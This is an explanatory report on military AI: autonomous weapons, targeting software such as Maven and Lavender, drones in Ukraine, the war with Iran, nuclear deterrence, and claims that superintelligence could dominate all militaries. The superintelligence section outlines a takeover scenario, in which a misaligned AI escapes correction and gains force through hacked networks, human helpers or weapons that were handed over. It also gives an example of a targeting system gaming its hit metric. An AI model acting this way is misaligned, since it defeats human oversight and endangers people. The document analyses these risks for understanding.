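# AI in military competition: autonomous weapons, deterrence and the claim that superintelligence would control all militaries

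## Basic ideas: autonomy in weapons, deterrence and superintelligence

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as steering a drone without a radio link, picking out vehicles in satellite images or proposing targets. Governments and lawyers have argued for more than a decade over how much of an attack a machine may carry out on its own. A second, more speculative argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Some writers expect that such a system, or whoever controls it, could overpower every armed force in the world, including nuclear forces.

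The arguments about autonomous weapons and superintelligence are only loosely connected, though people often conflate them. A weapon can pick its own target using crude software, and a far more capable AI might do most of its military work in laboratories and computer networks without ever steering a missile.

They do share a dependence on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Take a vision model, a program that learns to recognise objects in images. A developer first trains it on a large, varied collection of pictures, where it learns general features such as edges, textures and shapes. A delivery firm can then train it a little further on photographs of parcels so that it can sort them, while an army can train the same model on photographs of tanks so that it can recognise them. The chips, the code and most of what the model has learned are identical in both cases,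 so an inspector who looks only at those cannot tell which use the owner intends. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats AI as an enabling technology whose particular applications need separate judgement, and concludes that it makes little sense to ask whether AI as such is acceptable in war.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the steps from search to strike the "kill chain". The US Air Force counts six, which the Mitchell Institute (2023), an air-power think tank, lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Five plainer steps are enough here: find, identify, decide, strike and assess.

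Suppose a brigade is looking for enemy tanks behind a ridge. A drone's camera picks up a warm shape (find). A person or a machine has to establish that the shape is an enemy tank and not a tractor (identify). The next step is to decide whether to attack, which depends on whether the law allows it, who else is nearby and whether the target is worth the munition (decide). A weapon hits or misses the target (strike), and the drone checks whether a second shot is necessary (assess).

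The "decide" step in this sequence is a series of human choices, some made days before the shot, and a machine can take over some of them without taking over all. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international law professor Aurel Sari, describes how NATO plans attacks. Candidate targets move through a series of lists while staff check the intelligence, the legality of the attack and the likely harm to civilians. The crew that fires must still confirm that what it sees is the approved target. When a target appears suddenly, staff make the same checks in much less time.

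People usually describe a weapon's autonomy by saying that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these phrases to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.

| Position of the human | Find and identify | Decide | Strike | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
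| In the loop | Person, machine or both | Person picks the target or a specific group of targets | Machine may guide itself to the target | "Fire and forget" missile |
| On the loop | Machine | Machine, while a person watches and can stop it | Machine | Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun |
| Out of the loop | Machine | Machine, within limits that a person set beforehand | Machine | Harpy, a drone that hunts radars |

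In every row, either the human or the machine can assess the result. Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, searches, tracks, fires and assesses the result without any input from its operator during the engagement. The operator can call it off, but a veto is useful only if there is time to use it, and an incoming missile leaves very little.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Phalanx and Harpy both fit this definition, but a guided missile does not, even if it steers itself, because a person chose its target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, explains how autonomous weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). The user gives the weapon a "target profile", such as the radar signature or shape of a type of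 vehicle, and the weapon applies force when its sensors register a match. The user knows what kind of thing the weapon will attack, but may not know which one, or exactly when and where.

A weapon does not need AI to meet this definition. A landmine meets it because a weight on its sensor sets it off, and the ICRC notes elsewhere that the air-defence systems that meet it generally run simple rule-based software. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, and differences like this help explain why governments in the Geneva talks on these weapons have spent so long on definitions.

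The categories also depend on orders as much as on engineering. Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril, can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts an interview with Anduril's chief executive, according to which the operator still made the final decision on each attack. That puts the human in the loop, but different orders could remove them without any change to the drone.

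It is sometimes unclear whether a person chose a weapon's target. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for single tanks across the area, it is hard to say whether the commander or the swarm selected those targets.

Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons ask for meaningful human control. This standard, whose details are disputed, requires that a person understand and be able to govern each use of force. American policy uses a looser phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy does not require a human in the loop, although the political scientist Horowitz (2025) complains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Pentagon officials often cite such a rule. A commander can satisfy the policy by judging carefully when, where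 and why to release a weapon that will then pick its own targets.

### Software that advises

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. It may flag a vehicle in hours of drone video, forecast where enemy troops will move, or propose which of several targets to hit first. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons partly by when they are used. An autonomous weapon acts during the mission itself, whereas decision support can shape every stage from the choice of objectives to the assessment afterwards. Errors also have different consequences. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle may fire at the bus, but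 the same mistake by a decision-support system endangers the passengers only if a person accepts the recommendation.

That safeguard can weaken. An officer who has to review a hundred recommendations an hour has 36 seconds for each, and people tend to trust a machine that has usually been right, a habit psychologists call automation bias. Such a system still formally has a human in the loop, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human may become a passive approver.

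Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that software which selects targets and directs other weapons against them without further human intervention should itself count as an autonomous weapon. This follows from a definition based on function, since it should not matter whether the program that chooses the target runs in the drone or in a headquarters. But Bondar and Mande also want to cover any military AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include much software that only advises. Whether a human really makes the decision remains a more useful dividing line, provided someone checks that this happens.

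### Nuclear deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making a potential attacker expect too much harm from it. Nuclear deterrence does this through the threat of retaliation, so a government considering a nuclear attack must expect to lose its own cities. The threat works only if the victim can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability.

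Nuclear powers protect that ability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving launchers around by road, burying other missiles in hardened silos and keeping spare lines of communication. For retaliation to succeed, enough weapons must survive, the order to fire must reach them, and enough warheads must get through the enemy's defences. An attacker could in principle prevent retaliation at any of these stages, but would have to do so almost perfectly. If a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of a state's 1,000 warheads and missile defences stopped 80 percent of the remainder, ten would still arrive, and few governments would accept losing ten cities to win a war.

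Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. It can fail even when no government wants a war. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, and a rival that knows this has a reason to fire even earlier. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

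Missile defences can be dangerous. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike, so the other side may see it as preparation for a first strike and build more missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in 1972 largely for this reason, though the United States withdrew in 2002. Beliefs about a technology matter as much as what it can do, so one that only seems able to find submarines can still unsettle the states that rely on them.

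### Superintelligence and who would control it

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and strategy. A system could meet this definition without commanding any soldiers, factories or weapons, so anyone who claims it would have military power must also explain how it would turn its intellectual ability into force.

Many of those who expect superintelligence soon expect it to arrive through an intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. The pace of progress would then no longer depend on how fast human researchers can work. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert positions, explains that a state's small lead at the start could become one that no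 rival can close. If capability doubles every six months, a developer six months ahead has a system twice as good as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the system 64 times as good. These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not a forecast, because there is no agreed unit for capability, and chips or electricity may run short long before it grows that much.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage", which his book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses for a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Such a lead is hard to gain and keep. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945, but by 1949 the Soviet Union had built its own bomb. Today the holder would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation or make rivals believe that it could.

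Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. It differs from ordinary error, such as a drone hitting an ambulance because its camera was dirty, and from misuse, such as an operator ordering the drone to hit the ambulance. A targeting system trained to maximise confirmed hits would be misaligned if it learned to prefer abandoned vehicles, which are easy to hit and count just the same. It would be working well, but toward the wrong goal. In a weak system this wastes ammunition, while in a superintelligence it could mean that nobody is able to correct the goal afterwards.

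With these terms in place, the claim that superintelligence would control all militaries turns out to be three claims.

On the first reading, the state that has superintelligence could overpower the others. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known statement of this view. For this to happen, one state must get well ahead, its officials must be able to direct the system, and the system must provide a way to disarm nuclear rivals before they catch up or intervene.

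A second reading replaces the state with the company that builds the system. Companies have no armies, and their governments can arrest their directors and cut off their electricity. The company, or a few people inside it, would therefore have to keep effective control of the system against their own government's wishes, which might be possible if the armed forces had come to depend on it. To dominate foreign militaries as well, the company would need everything a state would need under the first reading.

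In the third reading, the AI itself would be in charge, so this reading drops the assumption that anyone can direct the system. Amadori and colleagues treat that assumption as the main dividing line between people who fear domination by a rival and people who fear human extinction or permanent loss of power. The third reading requires that the AI is seriously misaligned, that people fail to notice or correct this, and that the AI has some route to physical force, whether through hacked networks, human helpers or weapons that armed forces have already handed over. The AI could take over suddenly, or people could cede one function after another to AI systems until they have little left to decide. The gradual version could happen without an intelligence explosion or a leading state.

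Amadori and colleagues also describe a large group of experts who reject all three readings, because they expect AI to take over much human work without enabling anyone to prevail over every rival. The same evidence can make one reading more likely and another less likely. Better methods of controlling AI would make the third less likely and the first more likely, since a state can only use a superintelligence that follows its instructions. Proof that missile submarines will stay hidden would seriously weaken the first reading but affect the third much less, because an AI already inside a navy's command network would not have to find the submarines from outside.

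## How armed forces use AI now

Armed forces now use AI for much narrower tasks than any of these three readings would require. In Ukraine, it steers small drones over the last stretch to a target. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, it has sorted sensor data and proposed bombing targets. Staff officers also use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read reports and draft plans.

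### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine credits its attack drones with 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October 2026, about a thousand a day. The total comes from *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) by ArmyInform, the country's military news agency. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, attributes about 95 percent of battlefield strikes to drones, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. Drones' share of casualties could be quite different, because one glide bomb can injure far more people than one small drone. Neither figure separates drones with AI guidance from those a pilot steers all the way.

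President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The defence ministry reports that deliveries through its procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, a rise of about 270 percent rather than the 370 percent in the source's headline (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Russia discloses less. Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russian troops had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Zelensky claims that Moscow plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions* (Fratsyvir, 2026) attributes this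 figure to internal Russian documents that Ukrainian intelligence says it obtained.

If Ukraine's own figures are right, it builds roughly 27 drones for each casualty it inflicts with them. Many of those drones scout, carry supplies or intercept Russian drones, and *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) covers their use as interceptors. Many attacks also fail, and jamming is one of the main reasons.

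A pilot flies a typical small attack drone by watching video from its camera and sending commands back by radio. A jammer drowns out those commands with noise. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so jamming becomes more effective as the drone nears a defended target. If a tank carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, and the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 100 metres from the tank, the noise reaching the drone is 10,000 times as strong as the commands. A hill or a building may also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives. The link is therefore most likely to fail in the last few seconds of the attack, when steering matters most.

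Some makers avoid radio by controlling the drone through an optical fibre that unspools behind it. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, but it adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. The alternative is to have a computer on board steer the drone.

Onboard guidance usually starts when the pilot flies the drone towards a target, such as a truck, and marks it in the video image. A small computer on the drone stores that part of the image and searches each new frame for the same pattern. If the truck drifts left in the picture, the drone turns left until the truck is back in the centre, and it repeats this many times a second until impact. This tracking needs no radio link. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that such narrow and predictable tasks suit drones because they need little memory or processing power.

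Kateryna Bondar reports in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that by March 2025 drones in combat could recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre, up from 300 metres, and from 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. The longer range lets the pilot hand over control well before the jamming is at its worst.

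According to Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government quoted in Breaking Defense (2025), 10 to 20 percent of drone attacks succeed under manual control and 70 to 80 percent succeed with autonomous navigation. Bondar calls this a three- or fourfold improvement, though the ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. To have a 90 percent chance of hitting a target, a unit needs 15 drones if each attack has a 15 percent chance of success, but only two if each has a 75 percent chance. These calculations assume that attacks succeed or fail independently, and the rates are almost two years old, but even half the improvement would save many drones.

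People still do most of the other work. A crew plans the route, arms and launches the drone, flies it to the right area and normally decides what to hit. Afterwards, someone studies the video to see whether the attack worked. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard calls the current state "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The Ukrainian news agency UNN concluded in September 2026, in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS or a constant link"), that the technology could not yet fully replace the operator.

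### Drones that choose for themselves

Both armies are now also trying out drones that pick their own targets, which makes them autonomous weapons.

Long-range drones need more independence than short-range ones, because jammers block satellite navigation as well as the pilot's commands. They can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), points out that American Tomahawk missiles already did this in the 1980s. Today an ordinary camera and a cheap, small computer are enough.

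On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone that apparently had no remote pilot killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group that included the fatal drone sent no radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers inside, each costing a few hundred dollars. One held terrain images for navigation and code that, according to Ukrainian experts, showed which kinds of target the drone would recognise. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that buyers can get it through resale markets.

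The evidence is good but one-sided, because the officials and experts who examined the wreckage were Ukrainian. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the remains of the one that killed the three people. The drone's degree of autonomy is also debatable. Investigators believe that an operator programmed it to fly to a particular site, such as the petrol station, and that it then selected a target there, such as the propane tanks.

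Later strikes on Kyiv seem to have relied more on autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia attacked the city on 2 December with autonomously guided drones, and that analysts see the recent daytime raids as a way to train and calibrate such systems. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in a Financial Times report that a jammed drone running the standard program keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while one running another program strikes anywhere. The report is summarised in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* ("Russia increasingly strikes Kyiv with target-detecting drones"). If Beskrestnov is right, jamming such a drone over a city no longer makes it harmless and may cause it to hit a block of flats.

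Fedorov disclosed in July that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. By late August, no deaths from them had been reported, and machine vision was still in large-scale use only for the final approach to a target that an operator had chosen. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within the next few years. This does not look exaggerated, given what happened over Kyiv ten weeks after the article appeared.

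### Maven and the merging of sensor data

The best-known decision-support system is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by Matt Mande and Gregory Allen, explains how the system works. Maven gathers data that used to sit in separate systems, such as drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents, and puts it on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Vision models search the images, and a yellow box appears around each possible target. An analyst can then accept or correct the label.

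When an officer selects a target, another program compares the aircraft and other weapons in the area and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. For example, one jet might reach a missile launcher in four minutes but have little fuel left, while another would take nine minutes and have plenty. The officer sees both options, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

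Much of the gain comes from ordinary software engineering, because an officer who no longer has to copy coordinates between terminals saves time whether or not any AI is involved. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000, although an exercise is easier than a war. The claims about speed have weaker support. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain, which would make it fifty times faster if the two multiply.

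Maven has moved beyond the experimental stage. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a related system that coordinates fire between units.

### The war with Iran

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. That comparison probably overstates the software's contribution, because planners prepare target lists before a war begins and an air force can strike only as many targets as its aircraft and missiles can reach.

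The later pace is better evidence of how quickly the Americans could find new targets. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that on 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control, 1,500 air-defence and 1,450 industrial targets.

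The strikes did not end the war. Singh (2026), in *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran*, reports that in July the Americans bombed Iran for at least 12 nights in a row, hitting missile stores, coastal surveillance sites and air defences. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes the former American official Steven Feldstein, who thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

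Fighting continued into December, and American aircraft bombed the coast of the Strait of Hormuz almost every other day (DeCamp, *US Has Bombed Iran’s Coast Almost Every Other Day*, 2026). The Pentagon did not disclose most of its strikes in the two months before mid-November, according to officials who spoke to NBC News (DeCamp, *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran*, 2026), so there is no reliable total of strikes for the whole war.

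The number of these targets that AI found is also unknown. Cooper said in March that the forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) recounts an interview in which Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, called the war the first large combat operation really driven by AI. Palantir sells the Maven software, and both the company and the Pentagon declined to tell Al-Monitor how well the software had performed.

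On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Klare puts it at more than 170. The building had once belonged to a military base, and a preliminary Central Command assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show it had become a school. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Other press reports attributed the strike to ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

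These explanations are compatible, because a program that draws on an old map will repeat the map's mistake, and officers who must approve hundreds of targets a day have less time to notice it. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error. He also complained that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them.

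AI could in principle reduce such harm by spotting a playground in a satellite image or checking a target list against a current register of schools. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the first American uses of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after its introduction. Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced harm, though the rise does not prove that Maven was responsible, since the campaign may have changed in other ways.

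### Lavender in Gaza

Israel had already used AI to produce targets very quickly in Gaza, where a system called Lavender rated people instead of vehicles or buildings. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, after interviewing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Changing phones often or belonging to a chat group with a known militant could raise the score.

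A person becomes a target only when their score passes a threshold that someone has set, and a lower threshold produces more names and more mistakes. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army approved wide use of the lists after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent were correct. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

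At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of those people had little or no connection to a militant group. The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Abraham's sources had direct experience of the system but remain anonymous, and the military has not released records that would settle the matter.

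On either account, Lavender was decision support, not an autonomous weapon. But on the officers' account, the check covered only the target's sex, which cannot show whether a man is a fighter, so the software in effect made the most important part of the decision.

### Language models

Language models help people ask questions about the objects that vision models find. In late 2024, Palantir added Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to its software for classified networks. An analyst can type a question in plain English and receive a summary or several possible courses of action. The model can also search thousands of detections for patterns, such as lorries that visit the same warehouse every Tuesday.

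According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. A language model that does this is close to the "decide" step, though an officer still has to approve the result. A more mundane tool speeds up the notoriously slow process of searching the rules on which intelligence the United States may share with which allies.

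The Pentagon is changing which models it uses. In 2026 it moved to bar Anthropic in a dispute over permitted uses, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks. Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, has apparently been used in the war too. RT's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran* attributes the claim in its title to a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief. RT is a Russian state outlet, and the American government submitted the statement in a lawsuit over xAI's data centres, where it had a strong reason to stress their military value.

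Most soldiers encounter language models as chatbots for routine work. The Pentagon opened its own chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added models from xAI and OpenAI. About three million military and civilian staff can use it for unclassified work such as drafting documents, summarising regulations and analysing images. The Pentagon counted 1.1 million users within about two months, although that number includes people who tried it only once.

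Russians also use commercial AI models, which can benefit an army even without a contract with the company that makes them. *How AI is fighting in the war in Ukraine* (Poda, 2026) describes an Anthropic report that Russian operators hand entire espionage and weapons-development tasks to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

### China

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the evidence about its military AI comes from official documents, procurement notices and research papers instead of battlefields. Its government wrote in a 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese strategists use the term for war in which AI runs through weapons, intelligence and command, much as computer networks already do. The Pentagon, which has an interest in presenting China as a capable rival, described a related Chinese concept, "multi-domain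 precision warfare", in its 2022 report on Chinese military power. The idea, which is close to what Maven does, is to use AI and large amounts of data to find weak points in the American military system, such as a communications hub, and then strike them with several kinds of force at once.

Procurement records show what the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, wants to buy. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) studied 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Autonomous vehicles were a priority, particularly aerial and underwater ones, and the contracts also covered intelligence analysis, maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 contract award notices from 2023 and 2024.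 State-owned arms companies and military-linked institutes remained the leading suppliers, but many younger private firms and civilian universities also won contracts. Both studies relied on records the PLA publishes, which leave out classified purchases.

Chinese researchers also adapt commercial language models. In a 2024 paper, researchers, including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University later said that a system using the Chinese model DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The speed is plausible, but it does not show that the assessments were good. Papers and contracts like these show that China is working on the same functions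 as the United States, but not how many of the resulting systems Chinese units can use in combat.

### Which steps machines now carry out

Automation has gone furthest at the two ends of an attack, in finding possible targets and in guiding the weapon to them.

| Step | Small and long-range drones in Ukraine | Targeting software such as Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew, with software that highlights objects | Mostly software |
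| Identify | Usually crew, with software support | Software proposes a label and a person checks it |
| Decide | Usually crew; the drone itself in some Russian attacks and Ukrainian tests | Software ranks options and an officer approves |
| Strike | Pilot, or onboard guidance for the last stretch | Software suggests the weapon; aircraft and missiles deliver it |
| Assess | Mostly people watching video | Software sorts damage reports and people judge them |

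The Pentagon has demonstrated Maven in public and reporters have handled the wreckage of Russian drones, so the evidence for what these systems do is fairly good, but the evidence for how well they work is much poorer. Ukraine's casualty and production figures come from a government at war, and the best hit rates come from one of its former advisers. The CSIS account of Maven draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents and unnamed officials, and the figures for Lavender's error rate and review times come entirely from anonymous officers. Neither the Pentagon nor the Israeli military has published how often its officers reject targets proposed by software, which would be the simplest test of whether a person is really deciding.

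## The case for automating armed forces quickly

Some officials and military scholars think that requiring an officer to approve each strike is a weakness that a faster enemy will exploit. They want armed forces to automate more of their work soon. They expect automated forces to react faster, make up for a shortage of ships and troops, deter attacks and kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do. Much of this view became American policy in January 2026.

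### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, on 9 January. The six-page memo tells commanders to build an "AI-first" force and treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth argues in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

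The memo sets up seven projects, each under a single leader. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology firms to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain. Ender's Foundry works on simulations, and Project Grant works on deterrence. Open Arsenal works on turning intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours. The other two projects supply chatbots and agents for staff work.

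| Deadline in 2026 | What Hegseth ordered |
|---|---|
| 8 February (30 days) | Each service, command and agency picks at least three more projects to speed up and delivers a catalogue of its data; service chiefs and combatant commanders each name an AI lead |
| 10 March (60 days) | Each part of the Pentagon submits a plan for hiring and training AI staff |
| 9 April (90 days) | The AI office sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
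| 8 July (180 days) | Procurement officials write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services |
| 9 July (six months) | The seven projects give their first demonstrations to users |

Other orders have no end date. The military must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Exercises that make no real use of AI may lose funding.

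The memo lists existing programmes, the 2025 budget law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill and a reserve of withheld funds as sources of funding. It gives no total budget, so readers cannot work out the strategy's cost from it.

Agent Network has since started. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise commanders options "within seconds" and say that the agents do not select or strike targets themselves. The AI office is now called the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence". The new name does not mean the Pentagon has superintelligence. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's programmes continue but that Pentagon spokespersons would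 not confirm who runs Maven.

### Speed

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* that "speed defines victory in the AI era." James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). He predicts that any military that keeps people in the loop (approving decisions), or even on the loop (supervising and able to intervene), will lose.

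Lacey assumes that AI will soon match people at every cognitive task and will go on improving itself during a war. People would still decide whether to start the war, but after that, thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, would scout and attack together. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets lost 1,000 of them at the first target, software would immediately reassign some of the other 9,000. By the time an officer approved the change, the battle would have changed again. Officers would therefore do their work beforehand, by writing a statement of the commander's intent that might run to tens of thousands of pages.

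Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, explain why they expect human approval to fail even where the rules require it. Suppose software proposes three targets a minute and an officer needs a minute to check each one. After an hour 120 targets are waiting, and the last of them will wait another two hours, by which time a mobile launcher will have driven away. The officer will be tempted to approve targets in batches, accept whatever the software recommends, or change its settings so that fewer targets need approval. An officer who does any of these only appears to be in control. Hill and Gerras would rather build "empowered military AI", systems that openly make lethal decisions themselves, and test them hard against human experts.

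In the last part of their series, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that rivals will build such systems whatever the United States does. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, and authoritarian rulers may prefer machines to soldiers who could turn against them. They also quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

This argument mixes up two kinds of delay. Adding officers helps when there are too many decisions for one person, but not when a single decision has to be made within seconds, as with the missiles that Phalanx shoots down. Defence against drone swarms and hostile code probably requires similarly fast decisions. But an officer can take ten minutes to decide whether to strike a bridge or an ammunition depot, because the target will still be there.

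Outside air defence, good evidence supports automating the tasks surrounding a decision to attack, but almost none supports removing the person who makes it. Ukrainian drones with onboard guidance hit more often mainly because jammers cannot cut them off, not because their pilots were too slow. Lacey points to the 13,000 American strikes on Iran in 38 days, but that is about 14 an hour, and Global Security Review describes a process in which analysts verified the intelligence, lawyers reviewed it and commanders made the final decision. Multiplied together, Lacey's figures for Maven and Claude imply a fiftyfold gain in targeting speed, but that claim has weak support. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* lists shorter times from sensor to shooter and lighter workloads for analysts among the benefits of rapid deployment, but making a headquarters faster does not guarantee victory.

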